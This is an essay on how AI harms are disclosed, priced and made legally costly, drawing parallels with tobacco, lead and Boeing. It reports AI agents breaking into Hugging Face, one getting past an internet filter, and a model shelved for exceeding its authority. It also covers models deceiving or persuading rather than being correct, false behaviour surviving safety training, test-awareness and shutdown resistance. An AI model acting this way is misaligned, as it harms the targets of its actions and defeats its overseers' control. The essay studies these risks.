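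*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, raises other problems. The patients differed before and after, and adjusting for the differences may not have removed their effect. It is unclear whether the trial's random schedule assigned all the later patients to examinations without the software. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several clinics and among most of the doctors, which makes a fluke at one clinic unlikely but does not rule out a cause common to all four clinics, such as a heavier workload or the time of year.

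A Norwegian trial found no lasting effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

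| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors still had the software on other days and may have learned to rely on it. The Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether, so any such habit had time to fade. Pedersen and colleagues offer this explanation, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian measure also leaves out small growths, which may be mainly what the Polish doctors were missing, since they found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

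The Norwegian trial does not rule out a moderate loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio of finding a polyp, after versus before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, almost as much as in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

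Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software did not decline over three years. They caution that doctors may improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill to AI only in the Polish study, and another, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the research on colonoscopy inconsistent. A temporary loss while doctors are using the software seems plausible, but there is little evidence so far of a permanent one.

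Researchers could measure the effect only because the Polish trial required examinations without the software. If a clinic kept it on all the time, nobody would learn how well its doctors worked without it until the system failed or they moved to a clinic that did not have it. American scientists had a similar difficulty with lead when nearly all gasoline contained it. But a clinic can easily avoid this problem by turning the software off on a few random days.

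### Flaws that the developer cannot find

Boeing's chief technical pilot misled regulators unknowingly at first, then chose not to correct them once he learned the truth. An AI developer could mislead regulators unknowingly for much longer, because nobody can yet reliably explain why a large model gives a particular answer. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and no engineer writes down its aims.

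A model can therefore behave well in training for the wrong reason. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned to reach a place rather than to get the coin, and the researchers could not have seen the difference from its behavior in training.

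More capable systems could have the same flaw in a more serious form. If a developer rewards a model for answers that people approve of, the model may learn to be honest or merely to be convincing, and the two look alike whenever people can check the answers. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at persuading people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another, researchers trained models to give false information, and later safety training did not remove the behaviour. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

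These laboratory results do not show that any product on sale has a hidden aim of its own. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the end of 2025 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. The possibility of a hidden aim still matters because it separates whether a company is honest from whether its product is safe, two questions that the earlier cases usually combined. Cigarette companies hid a danger that their own scientists had recognized, whereas an AI developer could honestly tell customers that it had found no such flaw. That statement would be nearly worthless as evidence if the developer's tests could not have found one.

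A company can also choose not to find out whether its product is harmful. Wagner argues that makers have little reason to test for harms that others are unlikely to prove, so it matters how hard a developer looked and whether it published what it found. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published an account of the decisions that led to Bing Chat's threats. Microsoft fixed the product, but other developers could not learn from the mistake.

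Much of what outsiders know about AI models comes from the developers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists can rarely repeat the work, and the companies keep most details of their training data private. They also have stronger models in-house than the public can use. In these respects they resemble the lead industry when Robert Kehoe's laboratory dominated research on lead.

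Clair Patterson needed years of work to challenge the lead industry's research, but anyone with an internet connection can question a released chatbot, and researchers regularly publish its failures within weeks. Some companies also release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so outsiders can examine the models directly. Outside testing is still weakest on unreleased models and on flaws that appear only in rare situations, where it would be most useful.

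### Executives who warn of catastrophe

Cigarette companies told the public there was no proof of danger, whereas several AI companies have said that their industry could kill everyone. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that if the industry was not open about its risks, it could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them.

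Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a German group that campaigns on automated decision-making, thinks these warnings are a way of avoiding regulation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he argues that they draw politicians' attention away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and suggest that only the companies can control what they have built. He notes that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement and then praised the voluntary rules American companies had agreed to.

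The order of events fits his account, but it does not show what the companies intended. He has no equivalent of the cigarette companies' internal memos, and he thinks it unlikely that executives agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the call for a pause in March. Academics with no stake in these companies had been warning about these dangers for years. An insincere warning would also be risky for a company, because after a disaster it could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

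A company can give a sincere warning without losing many sales. The 2023 statement covered the whole industry and mostly concerned future systems, so it gave customers no reason to choose one company's product over another's. It may even have made the technology look impressive. Boeing would have lost far more by telling airlines that MCAS relied on one sensor than by saying that flying can be dangerous. A company's candour about AI is therefore easier to judge from specific disclosures that could lose it sales, such as a failed test or a break-in, than from general warnings. Anthropic made such a disclosure when it reported its three break-ins, even if it did so late.

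Companies can also be open about one kind of harm and defensive about another. Kayser-Bril observes that when Meta and YouTube were accused in 2026 of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak, as cigarette companies had. Meta also develops AI models. A company that warns that AI could cause human extinction might make the same argument when users blame its chatbot for an illness.

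### Does asking for evidence repeat the tobacco story?

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He said regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues argue that such demands for evidence can repeat what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook", which industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Under this strategy, a company can avoid having to prove its product is safe by persuading a government to wait for more evidence of harm.

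They give several reasons to expect the evidence on AI to arrive late. Developers choose what to disclose. Researchers find it easier to measure whether a chatbot insults people than whether it treats them subtly differently. There is no data on harms that have never happened, and a system may work well until it fails badly. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at one of the main AI conferences in 2023.

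Casper and colleagues mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues. It argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had ties to companies, including Meta, and that the essay did not mention these ties. The essay later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Casper and colleagues are right that readers should have known about the ties, which are a reason to check the essay's argument carefully but do not make it wrong.

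Supporters of evidence-based AI policy have good reason to worry that a government that acts early may choose the wrong rule and then struggle to remove it. They also reasonably want officials to ask how much danger AI adds to what already exists. A chatbot that repeats dangerous instructions from a public library adds little, but one that corrects a novice's mistakes could add a lot. Bommasani and other supporters accept that tobacco companies abused appeals to uncertainty. They want governments to speed up the search for evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

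The disagreement is smaller than the comparison with tobacco suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. They concede that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce evidence.

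Both sides can be right, because evidence too weak to justify a ban can still justify an inquiry. Suppose a product is worth $10 billion a year to its users and has a 5 percent chance of doing $100 billion of harm a year. A ban would cost $10 billion a year and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so a government should not impose one. Now suppose a $10 million inquiry would settle whether the product is harmful. It would have a 5 percent chance of leading to a ban that saves $90 billion a year on balance, so it is worth $4.5 billion a year, far more than it costs.

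The example assumes that an inquiry can answer the question before the harm occurs. This is fairly realistic for colonoscopies and mental illness, where researchers can compare groups of people, but much less so for a model whose hidden aim would appear only in a situation that nobody has tested. People who think the first clear evidence of such a flaw could be a disaster will want substantive rules sooner, while people who expect smaller failures first can wait for those failures. Comparing AI with tobacco doesn't show who is right, because smoking never threatened to do all its harm at once.

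The comparison is also uneven because cigarette companies were denying strong evidence, whereas researchers still disagree in good faith about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. By the time American officials were arguing over cigarettes in 1965, independent researchers had been publishing that evidence for 15 years. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which quotations come from the tobacco and climate debates and which from the debate over AI. The quotations sound alike, but people who were right to doubt the case against Bendectin could have said the same things. A better parallel may be Kehoe's promise that Ethyl would stop selling its fuel if anyone proved it hazardous, made when the industry was paying for nearly all the research.

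Casper and colleagues end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote after breaking with the company that "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because demands for proof also protected Bendectin's makers in court. But the remark describes fairly well what happens when the people asking for proof also control the means of getting it.

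*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, draws a similar lesson from tobacco. Cigarette companies distorted the public's understanding even when good evidence was available, so the report recommends that developers share their internal findings about risk and that independent experts check them. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers usually advise against writing down dangers, because a plaintiff may later find the document, and that a legal duty to keep records would counter this advice. When they surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had adopted most of their 15 proposals at least in part, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI.

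Most of these proposals apply to the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Polish clinics used specialized software from Olympus, which makes medical cameras, and the clinics' own records provided the evidence that their doctors had got worse. A developer could follow all 15 proposals without learning of such an effect, because only the hospitals, schools and firms that use AI can compare how well their people work with and without it.

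## Whether AI's hidden harms are being priced before a disaster

OpenAI has publicly accepted that its agents were responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The following months therefore show whether buyers, investors, insurers, regulators or courts penalize AI developers for such failures before one becomes a disaster. By December 2026, most of the visible consequences for developers had come from their own decisions to stop or delay work.

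### Sales and valuations since the break-in

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | About $6.7 billion (April to June) | About $10 billion (July to September) |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | About $11.6 billion (April to June) | About $16.8 billion (July to September) |
| OpenAI's valuation | $852 billion (March) | $1.25 trillion (November) |

Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, which relies on documents OpenAI had shown investors, reports that the company's revenue grew by about half in the quarter of the attack. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models in the same quarter, and its revenue grew by 45 percent, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its revenue had more than doubled the quarter before. Thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models,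 which would mean that buyers punished the quality they could see.

In November investors valued OpenAI 47 percent higher than in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, reportedly because of concern about the industry's infrastructure spending. The lower valuation could include some penalty for the break-in, but nobody outside the negotiations can separate that from the effect of investors' other worries.

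Rapid growth also makes a penalty hard to see. Tylenol's sales were steady before the poisonings, so the fall was easy to measure. If OpenAI's revenue grew by 50 percent but would have grown by 60 percent without the break-in, the incident cost it about $670 million in one quarter, even though its accounts would still show rapid growth. OpenAI also released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September and cut its prices, which makes it even harder to estimate what its revenue would have been without the break-in.

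Many of the figures are also unreliable. *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (The Rio Times, 2026) found no written statement from OpenAI about the November round. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. That gap equals $5 billion a quarter, which is half of what the company earned from July to September and far more than any plausible loss from the break-in.

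A small penalty would fit the earlier evidence. Karpoff and his colleagues found that companies lose little reputation when they harm strangers, and Hugging Face was a stranger here. OpenAI's customers have some reason to care, though, since a business that gives an agent access to its computers could be the next victim.

### What a share price can show

Event studies need shares that trade every day, and in July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, but its shares are a poor substitute. If the break-in had cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, or about $43 billion, Microsoft's part of the loss would have been about $11 billion, or 0.3 percent of Microsoft's own value. Microsoft's shares often move by more than that in a day for no particular reason.

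Investors can react sharply when an AI error is obvious. In February 2023, shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 8 percent in a day, erasing roughly $100 billion in market value, after an advertisement showed Google's chatbot Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors apparently took it as a sign that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

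Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, so researchers will be able to study how its share price responds to its next incident. They may still miss a moderate penalty. If the shares typically move 4 percent a day, chance alone will often produce a two-day change of 5 or 6 percent, and only a fall of about 11 percent, or about $140 billion at the current number of shares, would clearly stand out.

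Anthropic's stock market listing shows that investors will pay a great deal for a company that openly describes catastrophic risks. Nearly a third of its 335-page registration document covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that resist shutdown (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors ordered about six times the number of shares on offer. The price closed 17 percent above the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026)). The wider market fell by more than 2 percent that day.

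Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. The omission is partly explained by the purpose of a prospectus, which is to warn people who might lose money on the shares. But share prices in general have a similar limit.

If there is a 5 percent chance that a disaster will ruin Anthropic, a rational investor would pay about 5 percent less for its shares, which takes roughly $90 billion off the company's value. The discount is the same whether the disaster does $2 trillion of harm or $200 trillion, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. A share price can therefore reflect how likely a disaster is, but not how bad it would be for other people.

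### Developers that stopped their own work

OpenAI lost time to pauses that it chose to make. In August it announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. After an agent got past a filter on its internet access on September 20, OpenAI paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

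On September 28 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Boeing had a comparable warning from its simulator test of MCAS and delivered the aircraft anyway. If the report is accurate, OpenAI acted on its warning before the public had used the model.

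The August pause is weaker evidence of early correction because it came after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for shelving the model, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. It can reverse either decision at any time.

When Anthropic went public, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its systems for as long as safety required, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But the company warned in its registration document that delaying or restricting a model could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Thezvi thinks Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will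 not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

Outside shareholders will have little say in Anthropic's decisions. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most questions, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit. These arrangements protect managers from shareholder pressure whether or not they want to slow down for safety.

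### Safety that customers will pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models when the market rewards safer AI. In it, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations, which damages an agency's reputation or gets it fined.

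Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to pay for, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

An agency's cost for each booking is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the cost of accidents with minimal safety training, k is the agency's own safety data and n is the developer's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data is less useful to a travel agency than its own. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents.

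The agency adds data until the next example costs more than it saves. If λ is the price of one example and A measures how much the agency's profit falls when each booking costs more, it will want a total of

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

and will buy whatever the developer has not already supplied.

Suppose β is 1, so that doubling the data halves the accidents, and the agencies do most of the training themselves. If accidents become four times as costly to an agency, it will want twice as much safety data. If it bears only one percent of the cost of its accidents, it will want a tenth as much data as it would if it bore the full cost, and accidents will be ten times as common. This is like the chainsaw example, except that the buyer can purchase any amount of the precaution.

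Competition makes agencies spend more on safety than would be best for them as a group. A safer agency has lower costs, so it can take travellers from its rivals, and it ignores their losses. With five agencies offering similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical), each one buys about 1.9 times as much safety as would maximize their combined profit. But competition also leaves each agency with fewer bookings over which to spread the cost of safety, so adding competitors can reduce total spending on safety.

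The developer has a weaker incentive. In the main version of the economic model, it pays nothing for accidents and benefits from safety only because it can charge a higher fee for a safer AI model. It also spends the money on safety before the two sides bargain. If the developer can capture half of any saving, it will not make a $10 million safety improvement that would save the agencies $16 million, because it would get only $8 million. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them, but each bargains separately.

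In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum standard or larger fines would increase safety, but a very strict standard could make the business unprofitable and drive the developer out. Tsoy does not test the model against data on what companies actually spend.

The model works best for errors that embarrass a paying customer. It may explain why OpenAI would shelve an agent that ignores its limits, since such an agent could damage the business that hired it. But b includes only accidents that cause the agency a loss. The attack on Hugging Face would not count, because no customer of the agents suffered. A clinic also would not pay to prevent a loss of skill among its doctors if it had never measured that loss. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the model's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. On that measure, strong competition can even produce "too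 much" safety. That result could easily change if the measure included the people harmed.

### What insurers will and won't cover

An insurer could charge a developer every year for the danger its AI poses, long before a disaster. But Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, according to CBS News. It also said that the market for AI insurance is new and that it might not find cover on reasonable terms, or at all (IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026)).

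Insurers have also moved to exclude smaller AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies.

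An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the company, which gives it some reason to be careful. But the exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so insurance prices don't reflect the difference in risk between them. Insurers also have no reason to inspect the company's systems.

Some insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2025 the Canadian company Armilla has offered policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay legal claims when a chatbot performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, sells insurance for AI agents. These policies mostly cover errors that the businesses using AI would notice, which are also the errors that Tsoy's agencies would pay to avoid.

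Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but there are no claims from a catastrophe until it happens. If ten developers had each operated for three years without a disaster, their record would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly risk per company of between almost zero and about 10 percent. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover could then be anything up to about $1 billion a year.

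### Reporting rules and the right to sue

Governments have started to require developers to report serious incidents, which could give buyers and insurers some of the information they lack.

| | Deadline for reporting | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
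| European Union | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

California's reporting duty is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and took place during a test, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under this law.

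The reports go to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Officials may learn of a danger, but customers and investors will not learn which company reported it. Under the European code, the deadline runs from when a developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. Wagner describes the same reward for ignorance in the law on toxic chemicals.

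A $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A fine of 3% of annual revenue at the same rate would be about $1.2 billion, which is large enough to matter to a company.

California's law does not give victims a new right to sue. Americans must rely on ordinary state law, and courts are only beginning to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, which makes AI companions, over her teenage son's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether the chatbot was a product.

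Suing will be easier for European victims. A new directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. When a product's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove a defect or its effects, a court may presume them. People whose injuries appear slowly can claim for up to 25 years after a product goes on sale, instead of the usual 10. That would have helped many asbestos workers, though not those whose mesothelioma took forty years to appear. The directive covers only harm to individuals, so a hacked company could not use it, and it applies only to products sold after the deadline. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue AI companies for negligence.

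### A firm that cannot pay for the damage

Even perfect courts can't make a company pay more than it has. If a firm worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of harm, it bears at most a tenth of the loss, so s in the chainsaw example is at most 0.1. If the harm is $100 trillion, s is at most 0.01.

Suppose the firm is considering a new model that would bring in $20 billion of profit and has a 1 percent chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the public would lose $80 billion on balance. The firm's own expected loss is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so it expects to gain $10 billion and releases the model.

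In practice the victims would probably recover less than a tenth. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation consists largely of profits that investors expect, since the company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. A disaster would destroy most of that value before any victim reached court. Even the Manville trust, which took over most of the shares of a company that still made useful products, has paid only a small fraction of each asbestos claim.

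Developers inside larger companies have more to lose. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* puts Microsoft's market value at $3.8 trillion, so Microsoft could in theory bear up to 38 percent of a $10 trillion loss. On this measure, a start-up with little money is the most dangerous developer because it has almost nothing of its own to lose.

### Proposals to make developers bear more of the loss

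*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that the law require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes. Insurance normally makes people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, which economists call moral hazard. But an insurer can charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them and pay for safety research. Trout asks when these measures outweigh moral hazard.

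Trout expects the law to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, since customers already punish many smaller failures. It would cover only a few major developers and only the catastrophic risks that insurers usually exclude. Ideally the developers would jointly own a single specialized insurer that provides the cover. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, because it would then be insuring itself.

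A joint insurer would have an unusual reason to inspect its members, because each one would pay for the others' disasters, but it would have too few members to spread a very large loss. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who doubt that insurers make good regulators, have pointed to insurers that charged too little to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout lists three objections that the proposal must answer, which are the difficulty of pricing the risk, the influence of an insurance lobby and the danger of displacing regulation. Trout also has an interest in the proposal as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company did not fund the research.

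Insurance would also cover little of the unpaid nine tenths. If a firm worth $1 trillion buys $100 billion of cover, its victims can recover at most $1.1 trillion of a $10 trillion loss. The main benefits would be the inspections and a premium that managers must pay this year.

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) goes further, proposing that if one developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. If those others were worth $6 trillion together, the victims in the example could recover up to $7 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The firm at fault would still lose only its own $1 trillion, so the extra deterrence would have to come from its competitors, who would have a strong reason to watch it and press it to be careful.

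American nuclear operators already have a limited version of this arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each one buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, they all contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. The law caps their liability at roughly that amount. The Fukushima accident in Japan cost well over $100 billion.

Friedman's plan may work less well for AI. Nuclear operators do not compete closely, and inspectors can visit a reactor. AI developers guard their methods, and competition law could stop them from agreeing to slow down a rival. Each developer would also prefer that another company pay for the monitoring. A disaster bad enough to bankrupt one developer would probably make the others' share prices collapse just when they had to pay. Careful companies would also reasonably object to covering the losses of careless ones.

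Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, relies more on existing law. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (RAND, 2024), he and two colleagues argue that developers already have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. A developer that skips the safety practices its best competitors follow therefore runs a legal risk. Researchers and industry bodies can increase that risk by inventing better precautions and publishing them as standards, which a victim's lawyer can show to a jury. Legislators could also clarify when a developer must pay for crimes that other people commit with its model, a question on which states may differ.

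This would cost little and could start at once. But a jury compares a company's conduct with the best known practice, so if nobody in the industry knows how to find a hidden flaw, a developer that followed every standard would probably owe nothing. A victim must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury. Even a victim who wins can't collect more than the company has.

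### Penalties that come after an irreversible disaster

The companies in the earlier cases changed their behaviour after people had died, and others learned from the result. Two crashes led Boeing to redesign MCAS, which made later passengers safer. Learning from disasters fails if the first one leaves nobody able to investigate, sue or start again. The threat of a fine does not deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect it, and even a catastrophe that people survived could destroy both the courts and the company's assets.

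If preventing one death is worth $10 million, preventing the deaths of all 8 billion people is worth $80,000 trillion. A firm worth $1 trillion could lose only one eighty-thousandth of that, so the market and the courts together would give it almost no financial reason to prevent such a disaster.

Executives and their families would also die in an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, which gives them a strong reason to be careful whatever the courts do. That reason weakens when a company expects its competitors to build the dangerous system anyway. If its managers think the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent with their participation and 9 percent without it, they will weigh one percentage point of added risk against all of the company's profits. This is a charitable explanation of why a developer might sincerely fear the technology and still refuse to slow down alone.

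Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a modest injury that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk the developer ran. If there were 100 such near misses for every disaster, and a disaster would cause $9 trillion of harm for which nobody could collect damages, courts would need to add $90 billion to the damages for each near miss to cover that harm.

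American courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss. Judges would also have to guess how close a harmless-looking failure had come to catastrophe. The greater danger is that a company facing a $90 billion charge would have a strong reason to hide its near misses. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins in a system that imposed little penalty for doing so.

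Rules that apply before release do not depend on the company being able to pay damages or on anyone surviving to sue. A regulator can require tests, outside inspectors or a pause, and refuse permission until it is satisfied. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market this way. But she was asking about nerve damage, which doctors knew how to look for, and nobody yet has a reliable test for hidden aims in an AI model.
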